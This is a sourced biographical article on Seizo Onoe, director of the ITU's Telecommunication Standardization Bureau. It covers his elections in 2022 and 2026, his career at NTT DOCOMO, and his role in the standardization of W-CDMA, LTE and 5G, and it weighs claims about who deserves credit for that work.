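# Seizo Onoe: From NTT DOCOMO Engineer to Director of the ITU's Standardization Bureau

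## What post does Seizo Onoe hold, and how did he come to it?

Seizo Onoe is a Japanese radio engineer who directs the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau (TSB) of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. He took office in January 2023 after four decades with the Japanese telephone company NTT and its mobile subsidiary DOCOMO, where he worked on 3G, 4G and 5G mobile networks. In November 2026 the ITU's member states elected him to a second term, which runs to the end of 2030.

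### The ITU and the director's job

Governments founded the ITU in 1865 to make their telegraph systems work together. It now has 194 member states, and more than a thousand companies, universities and other bodies also take part. It has three sectors. The radiocommunication sector, ITU-R, manages the shared use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits. In the standardization sector, ITU-T, governments and companies write standards for telecommunications other than radio. The development sector, ITU-D, helps poorer countries build and use networks. A director heads each sector's secretariat, or bureau. According to the ITU's guide to the voting, other UN agencies have one elected head, but the ITU has five: a secretary-general, a deputy and the three bureau directors. The member states elect all five every four years at the Plenipotentiary Conference, the union's highest decision-making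 meeting.

ITU-T calls its standards Recommendations. One, H.264, is a method of compressing video that phones and streaming services use worldwide. Another, X.509, defines the certificates that web browsers use to check that a site is genuine. Recommendations are voluntary unless a national law adopts them, but manufacturers mostly follow them because equipment that ignores the common standard may not work with other companies' equipment.

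Experts from the member governments and companies draft these documents in study groups, and the members approve them. The director does not decide their content. In the usual procedure, a study group first agrees that a draft is ready, and the bureau then posts the text for four weeks of comments. If nobody raises more than an editorial point, the text becomes a Recommendation. Otherwise, the experts revise it and the bureau opens a second review, which lasts three weeks. If a dispute still remains, the text goes back to the study group. Texts with consequences for policy or regulation go through a slower procedure that gives governments longer to object. The study groups answer to an assembly of the members, which meets every four years.

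The director is left to run the organisation, which means managing staff, money and meetings, advising members on how to arrange their work, and handling relations with other standards bodies. The job also takes a good deal of persuasion, because a standards body has little to offer if its engineers stop coming. There are more than 100 meetings a year, according to Onoe's latest candidacy papers, which the ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, circulated to members in *Candidacy for the post of Director of the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau (TSB)* (2025).

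Onoe made his name in mobile radio, which lies largely outside this job. The ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau handles the treaty on the use of spectrum and the technical standards that go with it (ITU, 2022). For each mobile generation, ITU-R sets broad requirements under an official name, such as IMT-2000 for 3G, IMT-Advanced for 4G and IMT-2020 for 5G. The detailed specifications come from 3GPP, a partnership of regional standards bodies, including Europe's ETSI and Japan's ARIB. Operators and manufacturers have worked through it to write the specifications for the main mobile systems since 3G. The partners submit the finished technology to ITU-R, which checks it against the requirements and writes it into its own Recommendations. ITU-T sets standards for what surrounds the radio link, such as the fibre networks that carry mobile traffic onward, telephone numbering and security.

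Onoe heads the secretariat for part of the work of standardizing the communication network of the 2030s, while ITU-R and 3GPP are responsible for the radio side of 6G. *Election Result of Director of the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau* (2022), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, overstates his role by presenting him as the person who would be in charge of standardizing that network.

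### Forty years at NTT and DOCOMO

The CV that Bogdan-Martin circulated gives the main dates of his career:

- **1982:** joins NTT Public Corporation, at that time Japan's state telephone company
- **1992:** moves to DOCOMO at its foundation
- **2002:** takes charge of radio network development at DOCOMO
- **2008:** becomes head of research and development strategy, as a senior vice president
- **2012:** becomes chief technology officer, with a seat on the board, and stays in that post until 2017
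- **2017:** becomes president of DOCOMO Technology, the subsidiary that develops DOCOMO's technology
- **2021:** becomes NTT's chief standardization strategy officer
- **2023:** takes office as Director of the TSB

Sources differ on when Onoe became president of DOCOMO Technology. *Candidacy for the post of Director of the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau (TSB)*, which the then secretary-general, Houlin Zhao (2021), sent to the members for Onoe's first candidacy, gives 2015 in one passage but 2017 in the CV. Japan's foreign ministry also gives 2017, which fits the end of his time as chief technology officer, so 2015 is probably a mistake.

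Onoe had never worked for the ITU. His experience of standards came from industry, first in the negotiations over 3G and later on the boards of trade bodies. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *ONOE, Seizo CV*, he joined the board of the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, in 2012. From 2012 to 2020 he also sat on the board of the Next Generation Mobile Networks Alliance, where operators define what they want from future systems. In Japan, he chaired the assembly that approves ARIB's standards from 2011 to 2022. The papers that Zhao circulated also list ITU meetings to which he had contributed, including a radio workshop in 2011, a symposium in 2015 and the Plenipotentiary Conference of 2018.

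### The strategy post and the nomination of 2021

On 31 August 2021 NTT (2021) announced that Onoe would become its chief standardization strategy officer the next day. In the brief notice, NTT gave the purpose of the appointment as "further accelerating the standardization strategy of NTT Group" but listed no duties, so the scope of the job is hard to judge. The title placed him at the parent company with a group-wide role, after he had run one subsidiary of the mobile business.

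Japan nominated him at the same time. NTT's *Mr. Seizo Onoe is Nominated as 2nd Term Candidate for Director* (2025) dates the nomination to August 2021 and describes him as already holding the new post, although he took it up only on 1 September, the day the foreign ministry published the news. Neither NTT nor the government linked the two announcements, but they were probably connected. Having "standardization" in his title makes it easier for a government to promote an engineer as head of an international standards bureau, and Onoe was a candidate for most of his sixteen months in the post. The formal letter to the ITU, signed by the communications minister, Yasushi Kaneko, followed on 2 November.

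The government gave two kinds of reasons. For foreign readers, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Nomination of Mr. Seizo Onoe as a Candidate* (2021) stressed that he had led both standardization and technical development in mobile systems, had run a company, and had earned other countries' respect for his work. In a Japanese-language notice, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications was more open about the national interest. It expected the next director to deal mainly with the networks of the 2030s, and it tied the candidacy to Japan's international competitiveness in information and communications. Most governments that nominate candidates for such posts presumably reason in similar ways, but the ITU's constitution bars its elected officials from taking instructions from any government, including their own.

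### Three candidates

Two others stood, and they differed from Onoe more in where they came from than in what they promised.

Bilel Jamoussi of Tunisia was the internal candidate. In an election interview, ITU News Magazine's *Bilel Jamoussi* (2022), he cited his twelve years as chief of the TSB's study groups department and, before that, fifteen years in charge of standards at the equipment maker Nortel. He said that he would need no time to learn the job, and that he and his colleagues had brought 200 new companies into ITU-T in four years. He wanted to restructure the study groups, pass new standards on to projects in developing countries more smoothly, and develop hybrid and fully virtual meetings.

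Onoe also argued that his election would "ensure rotation among regions in TSB". However, the outgoing director, Chaesub Lee, came from South Korea, which the ITU places with Japan in its Asia and Australasia region. A win for Onoe would keep the post in that region for at least another four years.

Thomas Zielke of Germany, a lawyer and civil servant, headed the office for standardization and patent policy at the federal economics ministry and led his country's delegation to ETSI. He had earlier been a diplomat at Germany's mission to the UN and had run German industry's liaison office in Washington. His campaign brochure, the German Government's *Fresh approaches for new challenges* (2022), asked how to standardize artificial intelligence, 6G and financial technology, but his proposals were more general. He would open a process to focus ITU-T on the subjects most valuable to business, look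 for more members who would contribute to its standards, and cooperate more closely with other international standards organisations.

Onoe's programme had four headings: an open and inclusive programme, a new ecosystem, outreach worldwide, and efficient and effective management. He called it the "ONOE commitment", after the initials of the headings. He told ITU News Magazine (2022) that his first priority was outreach, by which he meant getting new standards into use across the world sooner, so that poorer countries would not wait so long for each new generation of technology. He expected that the more widely a standard spread, the more value people would get from it, and the more reason companies and governments would have to help write the next one.

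Under "new ecosystem" in his campaign, he argued that ITU-T owes its credibility to the involvement of governments from all over the world but must also keep pace with fast technical change, and that it can manage both only by working with other standards bodies and industry forums. That sounds like the lesson an engineer would draw from 3GPP, where companies did the detailed work and the ITU gave the result its official standing. In his vision statement, he suggested that the nodes of a network may one day negotiate with one another automatically, without an agreed standard. Someone would still have to provide guidance so that they operate properly, and ITU-T's role would have to change.

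Much of this overlapped with what the other candidates offered. All three promised to cooperate more closely with other organisations and to do more for industry, and both Jamoussi and Onoe gave developing countries a prominent place. The clearest contrast was in their CVs. One was a senior official of the bureau, another was a government standards lawyer, and the third was a company's former technology chief.

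### The vote of 30 September 2022

The Plenipotentiary Conference met in Bucharest, and the delegates voted on the TSB post on the morning of 30 September. The ballot is secret, and each member state has one vote if it has paid its dues and its delegates' credentials are in order. A candidate needs more than half of the votes to win. If no candidate wins in the first three ballots, the conference holds a fourth between the two leading candidates.

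Onoe won on the first ballot with 93 votes, above the required majority of 90, according to the official result from the ITU (2022). Jamoussi received 65 votes and Zielke 21.

The same notice gives the number of member states present and voting as 181, but the three totals add up to 179. The result sheet published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *国際電気通信連合（ITU）電気通信標準化局長選挙* (2022), also lists 179 valid votes. ITU rules exclude blank and invalid ballots, so two delegations must have cast ballots of that kind. The majority of 90 that the ITU announced supports this, since half of 179 is 89.5. With 181 valid votes the majority would have been 91, which Onoe would also have reached.

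Onoe passed the actual threshold of 90 by three votes, with 52 percent of the valid total. If four of his supporters had chosen someone else, the conference would have had to hold a second round. He would still have entered it as the clear favourite, since he led Jamoussi by 28 votes. Even if all four had gone to Jamoussi, the Tunisian would have needed all 21 of Zielke's votes as well to reach 90. The ballot is secret and governments often trade support across UN posts, so we cannot tell from the numbers whether the delegates preferred an engineer from industry or had merely been well canvassed by Japan.

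### The outsider's case

Onoe presented his lack of ITU service as an advantage. In *Acceptance speech*, delivered to the conference after the vote, Onoe (2022) called himself "an outsider of the ITU, which I humbly admit", and said that his private-sector background would bring a new diversity to the leadership. He noted that the new team also included the first woman to lead the union and its youngest deputy secretary-general.

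This was a fair description of his colleagues. Mario Maniewicz, whom the members had just re-elected to direct the Radiocommunication Bureau, had spent 34 years at the ITU, and Bogdan-Martin was moving up from directing the Development Bureau. It was a weaker point against his main rival, Jamoussi, who had worked in industry for fifteen years before joining the ITU. Onoe's claim rests on how recently, and at how senior a level, he had worked for the companies whose engineers write the standards. Whether that experience helps in running a UN secretariat has to be judged from his record in office. He still had an insider's knowledge to draw on, since a speaker's biography, 5G Italy's *Bilel Jamoussi*, lists his defeated rival as deputy to the director.

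In the same speech, Onoe accepted the title "father of 5G". Zhao had begun calling him that in June, at a reception Japan held in Kigali during an ITU conference. A compliment at a candidate's own reception is weak evidence, so Onoe's part in 5G and in LTE, the radio standard behind 4G, has to be judged on other grounds.

### Re-election in 2026

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Japanese Candidate for the Election of the Director* (2025) announced on 20 June 2025 that Japan would nominate him again. Other governments had until 12 October 2026 to name a challenger, and none did. The member states re-elected him as the only candidate on 13 November 2026, at the conference in Doha. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 noted in *ITU電気通信標準化局長に尾上誠蔵氏が再選 2030年末まで2期目* (2026) that neither the ITU nor the ministry had published his vote count, so it can't be compared with the 93 votes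 he received in 2022. The ITU did publish the count for Bogdan-Martin, who also ran unopposed and received 164 of 173 votes.

The lack of a challenger to Onoe suggests some contentment with him, because sitting directors can lose. At the same conference, Nele Leosk of Estonia unseated Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe as director of the Development Bureau. In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, Fiona Alexander (2026), a former US government official, welcomed the outcome as leaving democratic countries in charge of the ITU's leadership, and observed that African countries no longer had a place in it. The ITU is now further from the regional balance that Jamoussi had argued for four years earlier. Two of the five posts go to Asia and Australasia (Onoe's and that of the new deputy secretary-general, Adel Darwish of Bahrain), two to Europe and one to the Americas.

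Onoe's second term runs from January 2027 to December 2030. The ITU's constitution limits officials to two four-year terms in any one elected post, so he cannot run for this post again, but he could run for one of the other four elected posts.

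## How was he trained, and what did he contribute to 3G?

Onoe studied electronics at Kyoto University. He received a bachelor's degree in 1980 and a master's in 1982, according to the CV in *ONOE Seizo*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. His graduate research was on digital mobile radio, at a time when mobile telephones were still analogue. He used donated hardware that engineers had designed for fixed lines running at 1.544 Mbit/s. He then joined NTT's laboratory at Yokosuka, according to *Honorary Member Seizo ONOE*, a citation from IEICE, Japan's main society of electronics engineers. There he first worked on the analogue network's control signals, which a phone and the network exchange to manage a call.

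The analogue car-telephone service had opened in December 1979 and had only about 10,000 subscribers when Onoe arrived. Some of his colleagues were already developing a high-capacity version. In *ドコモの研究開発から振り返る移動通信の歴史，さらに未来へ* (2018), a roundtable of former DOCOMO engineers in the NTT DOCOMO Technical Journal, he recalled thinking that they were counting on growth too early. PDC, the digital system that followed in the 1990s, peaked at 40 million subscriptions.

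PDC was a purely Japanese system, however, so its phones did not work abroad. Onoe said the original idea of 3G was to fix this with a single global standard that would let ordinary travellers use their phones abroad, and to offer data at up to 2 Mbit/s.

### How W-CDMA works

PDC and its European counterpart, GSM, kept callers apart by giving each a frequency and a time slot. In W-CDMA, all callers use the same 5 MHz band at the same time, and codes keep them apart. The transmitter multiplies each bit of a message by a much faster series of +1s and −1s, called chips. The chip rate, the number of chips sent per second, is 3.84 million in the finished standard.

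Suppose a base station serves two phones with codes four chips long. Phone A has the code +1, +1, −1, −1 and phone B has +1, −1, +1, −1. The station sends the bit +1 to A and −1 to B, and the two signals add up to 0, +2, −2, 0. Phone A multiplies this combined signal by its own code, chip by chip, and adds up the results, which gives 0 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 4. The sum is positive, so its bit was +1. Phone B does the same with its own code and gets −4, so its bit was −1. Neither signal affects the other phone's result, because the two codes multiplied together chip by chip sum to zero.

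Codes in the real system vary in length. With 256 chips to a symbol, a channel carries 15,000 symbols a second, and with four chips it carries 960,000. One band can therefore carry both slow and fast services, but the fast ones get less protection from interference.

Neighbouring cells reuse the same short codes, so each base station multiplies everything it sends by a second, much longer code of its own. This scrambling code is 38,400 chips long and repeats every 10 milliseconds. A phone that has just been switched on must identify which scrambling code the local station uses and when the code begins before it can decode any messages. It also has to pick the station it receives best, usually the nearest, because connecting to a distant one would require more transmission power and cause more interference for everyone else on the band.

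American engineers had avoided most of this problem in IS-95, the CDMA system already in use in the United States. All IS-95 base stations share one code, and each starts it at a different moment. The phone has only one code to look for, but it can tell the stations apart only if they all keep exactly the same time. They take that time from GPS satellites, whose signals are hard to receive indoors. W-CDMA stations have different codes, so they need no common clock. NTT DOCOMO's *W-CDMA Technology Supporting Third-Generation Mobile Communications System* presents this as a way to cover indoor and outdoor areas with one seamless system. However, the search takes longer, and Zeng, Annamalai and Bhargava (2000), in *Harmonization of Global Third-Generation Mobile Systems*, also noted slightly poorer performance than with synchronized stations.

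### Finding a base station quickly

The finished specification has 512 main scrambling codes. A phone that tried each of them at each of the 38,400 possible starting points would have nearly 20 million combinations to check. 3GPP defined a search in three stages instead, which *Cell Search Algorithms for WCDMA Systems* takes as its starting point:

1. **Find the slots.** Each 10-millisecond frame has 15 slots, and every base station opens every slot with the same short signal. The phone looks for that one signal at 2,560 possible positions.
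2. **Find the group.** The 512 codes fall into 64 groups of eight. In each slot the station also sends one of 16 other short signals, and the series of 15 identifies its group. No series matches another, even when shifted, so the phone also learns where the frame begins. There are 64 × 15 = 960 possibilities.
3. **Find the code.** The phone tests the eight codes in that group against the pilot, a known signal that the station sends all the time.

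That makes about 3,500 checks, but the count is rough because the checks differ in length and a phone repeats them to overcome noise. 3GPP's *Technical Discussion Materials related to OHG Proposal* (1999) gives a draft list of series for the second stage, with 32 groups. The series for the first group begins 13, 5, 15, 6, 13, 13, 15. A phone that receives 6, 13, 13, 15 can therefore determine that the station is in group one and that reception began at the fourth slot.

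Strictly, it was the separate codes that made GPS unnecessary. The fast search made separate codes practical.

### How much of this was Onoe's work?

As far as the publications show, the fast search was the work of Higuchi, Sawahashi and Adachi, not Onoe. They proposed it in *Fast Cell Search Algorithm in Inter-Cell Asynchronous DS-CDMA Mobile Radio*. In 2000 they reported tests of it in *Experiments on Fast Cell Search Algorithm Using Scrambling Code Masking for W-CDMA*, and estimated that, with 512 codes in 16 groups, a phone could finish the search within about 720 milliseconds in 96 percent of cases.

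IEICE credits Onoe with proposing W-CDMA as the radio method for 3G and with presenting research results ahead of other countries. In an earlier citation, it credited him with conceiving W-CDMA. Societies write such texts to justify an honour, and they tend to credit one person with a team's work. Kota Kinoshita, a former chief technology officer of DOCOMO, gave a different account at the roundtable. He said that the head of development announced soon after PDC was finished that the next system would be W-CDMA, and that a research team built the trial equipment. He did not name the head or the team.

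Onoe's part in the standardization is better documented. He was in the DOCOMO delegation at the decisive European meeting in 1998. A year later, he joined the team that carried out the compromise with the Americans. He also chaired an ARIB board on international specifications for 3G until 2005, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. It seems fair to call him one of the engineers behind W-CDMA and one of its main negotiators, but not its sole inventor.

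### Two votes in Europe

DOCOMO needed foreign allies to keep its system from becoming as isolated as PDC. According to Kinoshita, Nokia's technology chief saw the trial in Japan, judged that DOCOMO was about two years ahead, and went home to talk to his counterpart at Ericsson. Nokia and Ericsson then offered to unite Europe behind DOCOMO's radio technology if the control protocols came from GSM.

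Siemens, Motorola, Alcatel and others had a rival scheme, TD-CDMA, which separates users by time slots as well as codes. Karlsson and Lugn write in *Battle on several fronts*, part of a history of Ericsson, that people grew so tired of the acronyms that they called W-CDMA "Alpha" and TD-CDMA "Delta". Two other concepts had almost no support.

ETSI, the European standards institute, had to make the choice. Its members' votes are weighted by size, and a decision needed 71 percent of the weighted vote. In a trial vote at a meeting in Madrid in December 1997, W-CDMA won 58.45 percent and TD-CDMA 41.55 percent, according to minutes that Apple later attached to a filing in its patent dispute with Nokia.

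Six weeks of lobbying followed. Most manufacturers favoured TD-CDMA and most operators W-CDMA, so some operators faced voting against equipment makers from their own countries. A week before the final meeting, the leading operators agreed in Rome to support W-CDMA together. Thomas Beijer of the Swedish operator Telia, quoted in Ericsson's *Drama at ETSI*, said their reasons were more political than technical, because they wanted peace over standards and Japan on board. DOCOMO's support was therefore valuable to the W-CDMA camp, apart from the merits of its radio design.

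In the vote in Paris on 28 January 1998, W-CDMA received 61.1 percent and TD-CDMA 38.7 percent, according to ETSI's *Executive Summary SMG#24bis* (1998). By Ericsson's count that was 931 votes to 589, which left W-CDMA about 150 votes short of the threshold. Onoe was on the attendance list, but DOCOMO was a non-voting observer, and his colleague Kiyoyuki Tsujimura spoke for the company.

Ericsson and Nokia had prepared a compromise and discussed it with Siemens beforehand. W-CDMA would have the paired bands, where phones and base stations transmit on separate frequencies, and TD-CDMA would have the unpaired bands, where they take turns using the same frequency. The members adopted it by consensus the next day. The paired bands were much more valuable, and Ericsson's *Capitulation* notes that no European country had put TD-CDMA into use when the history was written.

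### W-CDMA against cdma2000

The next opponent was the American company Qualcomm, which had developed IS-95 and wanted 3G to evolve from it. Its proposal, cdma2000, kept GPS timing and used 3.6864 million chips per second, exactly three times the IS-95 rate. W-CDMA then used 4.096 million.

Patents made the quarrel worse. In the spring of 1998 Qualcomm announced that it would not license its patents for W-CDMA, and Ericsson replied that it would withhold its own from cdma2000. In a letter that December, the US secretaries of state and commerce accused the European Union of restricting competition in 3G. Ericsson's *A new fight* interprets the letter as a threat of trade war. Onoe recalled that the contest had become partly a trade dispute, and that he had wondered whether 3G would ever be finished.

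Two things ended the deadlock. In March 1999, Ericsson and Qualcomm settled their lawsuits and agreed to license patents to each other. Qualcomm (1999) told investors to expect a one-time charge for the deal. Meanwhile, the operators had begun to negotiate among themselves.

### The operators' compromise

Ten operators formed the Operators Harmonization Group in November 1998, and by the following summer it had 38 members. Li Mofang of China Telecom chaired it, with working chairs from AirTouch in the United States and Bell Mobility in Canada. AirTouch Communications' *OHG Agreement* (1999) includes Onoe on a provisional list of 13 people for the "transition team", which was to answer the standards bodies' questions and see the agreement through. It does not name him among the group's leaders.

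The group reached that agreement in Toronto in May 1999. There would be one CDMA standard with three modes: W-CDMA, cdma2000 and a mode for unpaired bands. Three technical points had kept the first two apart:

| | W-CDMA before | W-CDMA after | cdma2000 (unchanged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rate, million per second | 4.096 | 3.84 | 3.6864 |
| Common pilot signal | Takes turns with other data | Continuous, on its own code | Continuous, on its own code |
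| Common clock for base stations | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, from GPS |

The new chip rate was exactly fifteen-sixteenths of the old one. The companies that worked through the options for 3GPP found that the least disruptive way to accommodate it was to cut the number of slots in a frame from 16 to 15. Keeping the old structure would have stretched the frame beyond 10 milliseconds, and speech coders deliver their output in multiples of 10 milliseconds. Changing the code lengths was not an option because they had to remain powers of two.

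Supporters of W-CDMA had wanted the fastest possible chip rate to increase capacity, but American operators with IS-95 networks could not go above 3.68 million chips per second without losing compatibility with their existing equipment. The change reduced the difference between W-CDMA's rate and cdma2000's from 11 percent to 4 percent. RCR Wireless News' *HARMONIZATION EFFORT TAKE-OR-LEAVE PACKAGE* reported that AirTouch had said it would accept two rates within 5 percent of each other, because manufacturers could then still make dual-mode phones cheaply. Ericsson had already offered the group's figure of 3.84 million in December 1998, according to RCR Wireless News' *CDG OFFERS COMPROMISE ON 3G, BUT NOT ON CHIP RATE*, and later withdrew the offer.

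The W-CDMA side conceded two of the three points and the American cdma2000 side none, which lends some support to Beijer's complaint that "harmonization" meant adapting one system to the other. But W-CDMA kept the feature that mattered most to its design, base stations that work without GPS, and the changes did it little harm. The agreement also ended the delay, which DOCOMO in particular needed because it planned to launch in 2001. Onoe concluded that W-CDMA had become a standard almost in its original form, although the world had not got the single system it set out to create.

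Qualcomm was not among the manufacturers listed as supporting the Toronto text, but in June it joined DOCOMO, Ericsson, Nokia and others in asking 3GPP to adopt the new chip rate and pilot. The ITU's radio experts endorsed the harmonization the same month, according to the ITU's *Major progress in Beijing on standardization of IMT-2000* (1999). By November the ITU had approved a standard with all three modes (Wireless Design Online, 1999).

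### The launch and the slow start

DOCOMO and its suppliers now had about two years to turn the specifications into a working network. They had already simplified the task. Early designs included four bandwidths, up to 20 MHz, but the standard kept only 5 MHz because that was enough for 2 Mbit/s. According to NTT DOCOMO's *W-CDMA Technology Supporting Third-Generation Mobile Communications System* (1999), this choice also let the engineers finish the detailed specifications early.

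DOCOMO launched its 3G service in October 2001, but it was a commercial disappointment for several years. The company had spent heavily to build the network separately from its 2G system, and early income was modest. Kiyohito Nagata, who led handset development, said at the roundtable that he had spent more in the three years when 3G failed to take off than at any other time. Manufacturers had also invested heavily, hoping to sell the same phones everywhere, but foreign customers then asked them to add GSM, which required more development.

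Onoe called the 3G business in those years disastrous, with no prospect of recovering the investment. He was also cautious about what Japan had gained from winning the argument over standards. Its proposal had spread around the world, he said, but how much that helped Japanese industry depended on the manufacturers and their markets. Kinoshita recalled that DOCOMO's engineers worried the company might not let them build a fourth generation after 3G.

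## How did he help to start LTE, and was he right about 5G?

DOCOMO's research on a fourth generation was going well, and in tests its engineers sent data at 100 Mbit/s in 2003 and at 1 Gbit/s in 2004. The obstacle was 3G's poor start. Onoe (2018), in *5G*, recalled that "people did not like the term 4G". Operators that had not yet recovered the cost of their 3G networks had little reason to plan another.

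DOCOMO therefore proposed to improve 3G first, calling the improved system Super 3G, and then build 4G on top of that. *Super 3Gの概要および標準化活動状況*, by Takehiro Nakamura and Sadayuki Abeta, gave two aims for Super 3G, which were to provide a smooth path to 4G and to keep 3G competitive for longer. Super 3G would count as part of 3G and use the frequencies that governments had already assigned to 3G. This suited operators that had paid for 3G licences and wanted to get more out of them.

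The name was diplomatic, because Super 3G ended up replacing W-CDMA's radio method altogether.

### From a slide to a standard

Before March 2004, Onoe made a slide for a meeting with an influential equipment maker, which he has not named. It showed standardization starting in December 2004, specifications approved in 2007 and equipment finished in 2009. He later presented the slide as proof that he could predict the mobile market, but it is better evidence of planning, since DOCOMO helped to set the timetable and then worked to keep it. The 2007 date was only roughly right, because 3GPP approved the core radio specifications that year but did not complete the first full release until the end of 2008.

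Nakamura and Abeta say DOCOMO put the idea forward in early 2004, which fits the slide. NTT DOCOMO's *「第11回日本イノベーター大賞 特別賞」受賞*, a notice about a prize for Onoe, gives the date as May instead, and says he then led visits to equipment makers and other leading companies to ask for their support.

In November 2004, Ericsson hosted a 3GPP workshop in Toronto on the future of 3GPP's radio network, where Nakamura presented Super 3G. *Report of the 3GPP TSG RAN Long Term Evolution Work Shop* (Gutiérrez Miguélez, 2004) reproduces DOCOMO's summary, including a footnote in which DOCOMO assured the others that it did not intend to discuss 4G in 3GPP. Other companies also wanted a successor to the existing 3G radio. Vodafone asked for a major step that operators could deploy from around 2010, Nokia wanted peak speeds of up to 200 Mbit/s, and Ericsson argued that planning had to start at once.

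A month later, in Athens, DOCOMO and 25 other companies asked 3GPP to open a formal study. Their proposal, document RP-040461, which 3GPP (2004) circulated with a DOCOMO paper on the wider network, set these targets:

- peak speeds of about 100 Mbit/s to the phone and 50 Mbit/s from it
- two to four times as much data from the same amount of spectrum
- a delay of less than 10 milliseconds across the radio network
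- channels of various widths, up to 20 MHz

The companies planned to finish the study by June 2006 and the core specifications by June 2007. Onoe has pointed out that their text contains neither "4G" nor "LTE", and uses "long-term evolution" only as an ordinary phrase. But the abbreviation was already in use, as 18 of the companies also submitted slides to the same meeting headed "3G long-term evolution (3G LTE)" (3GPP, 2004).

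3GPP approved the study, finished it in September 2006 and began writing specifications. DOCOMO began building prototypes that year and reached 250 Mbit/s outdoors in February 2008, according to IEICE's *Implementation of LTE*. The Swedish operator TeliaSonera opened the first commercial service in Stockholm in December 2009, with equipment from Ericsson. DOCOMO launched its own on 24 December 2010.

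### What LTE changed

The main change was in how users share the band. A W-CDMA chip lasts about 0.26 microseconds. If part of the signal bounces off a building and travels 300 metres further, it arrives a microsecond late, or about four chips behind. A band four times as wide would have chips a quarter as long, so the same echo would arrive about 15 chips behind and the receiver would need to do more processing.

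LTE avoids this with OFDMA, orthogonal frequency-division multiple access. It divides a 20 MHz channel into 1,200 narrow subcarriers, 15 kHz apart, and sends a slow stream of data on each. Each symbol lasts about 67 microseconds, so an echo one microsecond late overlaps only 1.5 percent of it, and a short guard interval absorbs the overlap. The base station can give each user a different set of subcarriers every millisecond. Phones transmit with a related method, SC-FDMA, whose lower power peaks put less strain on their amplifiers.

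Base stations and phones also use several antennas to send separate streams of data on the same frequencies, which the receiver can tell apart because each takes a slightly different path. To reduce delay, LTE sends data in one-millisecond blocks and moves most of the separate 3G controller's tasks to the base stations. 3GPP assessed six radio schemes before choosing the combination of OFDM and SC-FDMA as its working assumption in December 2005.

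### Was he the father of LTE?

His official ITU biography, *Seizo Onoe*, says the industry knows him as "the father of LTE". The Japanese government used the same title in the nomination text for his 2022 campaign, printed in the ITU Association of Japan's *Standards for Connecting the World Through Technological Innovation* (2022), but neither source is neutral.

Ericsson has a competing story. In *The main approaches to 4G*, Karlsson and Lugn describe LTE as Ericsson's own main approach and leave DOCOMO out. In their list of company milestones, they say that the American operator Verizon decided the contest over 4G in November 2007 by choosing "Ericsson's" concept. *How LTE conquered the globe* (2012), which Ericsson appears to have written, gives DOCOMO more credit. It traces LTE to a joint research project with DOCOMO on Super 3G in 2004 and says that the two companies and other partners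 settled on OFDMA together. China Mobile, Huawei, Samsung and others had also supported OFDM at the Toronto workshop, so no single company can take credit for that choice.

Thousands of inventions went into LTE, and Ericsson's engineers have a strong claim to some of them. Eight Ericsson employees were nominated for the European Inventor Award in 2014, according to the company's *2010*.

The case for Onoe is that he got the work started. The list of companies on the December 2004 proposal is alphabetical except that DOCOMO comes first, which suggests that the others accepted it as the lead. Nakamura, also from DOCOMO, was in charge of the study, while Onoe was the senior manager who promoted the idea and recruited allies. Onoe was also first author of *3G evolution scenario toward 4G* (Onoe, Nakamura and Higuchi, 2007), which set out the idea for other researchers. Calling him the "father"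 of LTE is defensible if it means that he organised the start of the project, but misleading if it suggests that he invented the technology.

The reasons given for his awards mostly support this reading. IEICE's 2011 achievement award for LTE went to Onoe for the Super 3G concept, starting the study and leading the radio side; to Toshio Miki for the phones; and to Hiroshi Nakamura for the core network. Onoe received the 2012 Japan Innovator prize for his large role in making LTE an international standard. IEICE's *Honorary Member* also lists a science ministry prize in 2014 and Japan's Medal with Purple Ribbon in 2018, both for LTE, and three earlier awards for W-CDMA.

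His most prominent international honour is the Jagadish Chandra Bose Medal in Wireless Communications from IEEE, the world's largest association of engineers. He was the medal's first recipient, in 2025. The citation, which NTT (2024) published, praises his work on the "development, collaborative facilitation, and deployment" of 3G and 4G.

It does not mention 5G, although Zhao, as the ITU's secretary-general, had called him "the father of 5G" in 2022 and Onoe had accepted the title as "a humbling blessing". DOCOMO researched and tested 5G while he was its technology chief, but there is no record that he helped to start 5G in the way he helped to start LTE. At the time, he was better known for doubting claims about it.

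### The campaign against HSPA+

While 3GPP was finishing LTE, it was still improving W-CDMA. HSPA, an upgrade for faster data, had an extension, HSPA+, that could run on much of the equipment operators already owned. Onoe recalled that in 2008 a trade magazine expected LTE to cover the world, but a year later described it as the minority choice behind HSPA+.

He wanted the extension, HSPA+, stopped. At an event during the 2009 Mobile World Congress, the industry's main trade fair, he said it was a way for vendors to get money from operators. His official reason was that it would make things complicated. His opposition was awkward because he had won support for Super 3G by promising to evolve 3G. Nokia had foreseen the conflict at the Toronto workshop, where it insisted that the long-term project must not hold back improvements to existing 5 MHz systems.

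Onoe lost, and 3GPP went on to specify a version that combined eight HSPA carriers, or 40 MHz of spectrum. He later noted with some satisfaction that nobody deployed it. This vindicates him only on the eight-carrier version, because many operators deployed simpler versions of HSPA+, which gave their customers faster data before LTE phones were common.

### The 5G myths

By 2016 the problem had reversed. Onoe complained that in the early 2000s there had been a real 4G technology that nobody would call 4G, whereas now everyone talked about 5G although it had no content yet. Fierce Wireless' *DoCoMo CTO tries to debunk myths about 5G* lists the seven beliefs that he attacked in a speech in Kuala Lumpur:

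1. 5G is all about millimetre waves, which are very high frequencies with a short range.
2. It is a system for hot spots.
3. It needs new spectrum.
4. It is whatever the ITU defines as IMT-2020.
5. It replaces 4G.
6. Everything in it has to be new.
7. It requires heavy investment.

The second worried him because it could become self-fulfilling. If engineers designed 5G for small cells in busy places, operators could not afford to bring it to the countryside.

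He was largely right about hot spots. Baburajan (2026), in *Ericsson Mobility Report*, reports Ericsson's forecast that 5G will cover 65 percent of the world's population by the end of 2026, which a hot-spot system could not do. But coverage in Africa is only about 20 percent, so the gap he feared exists even without a design based on small cells.

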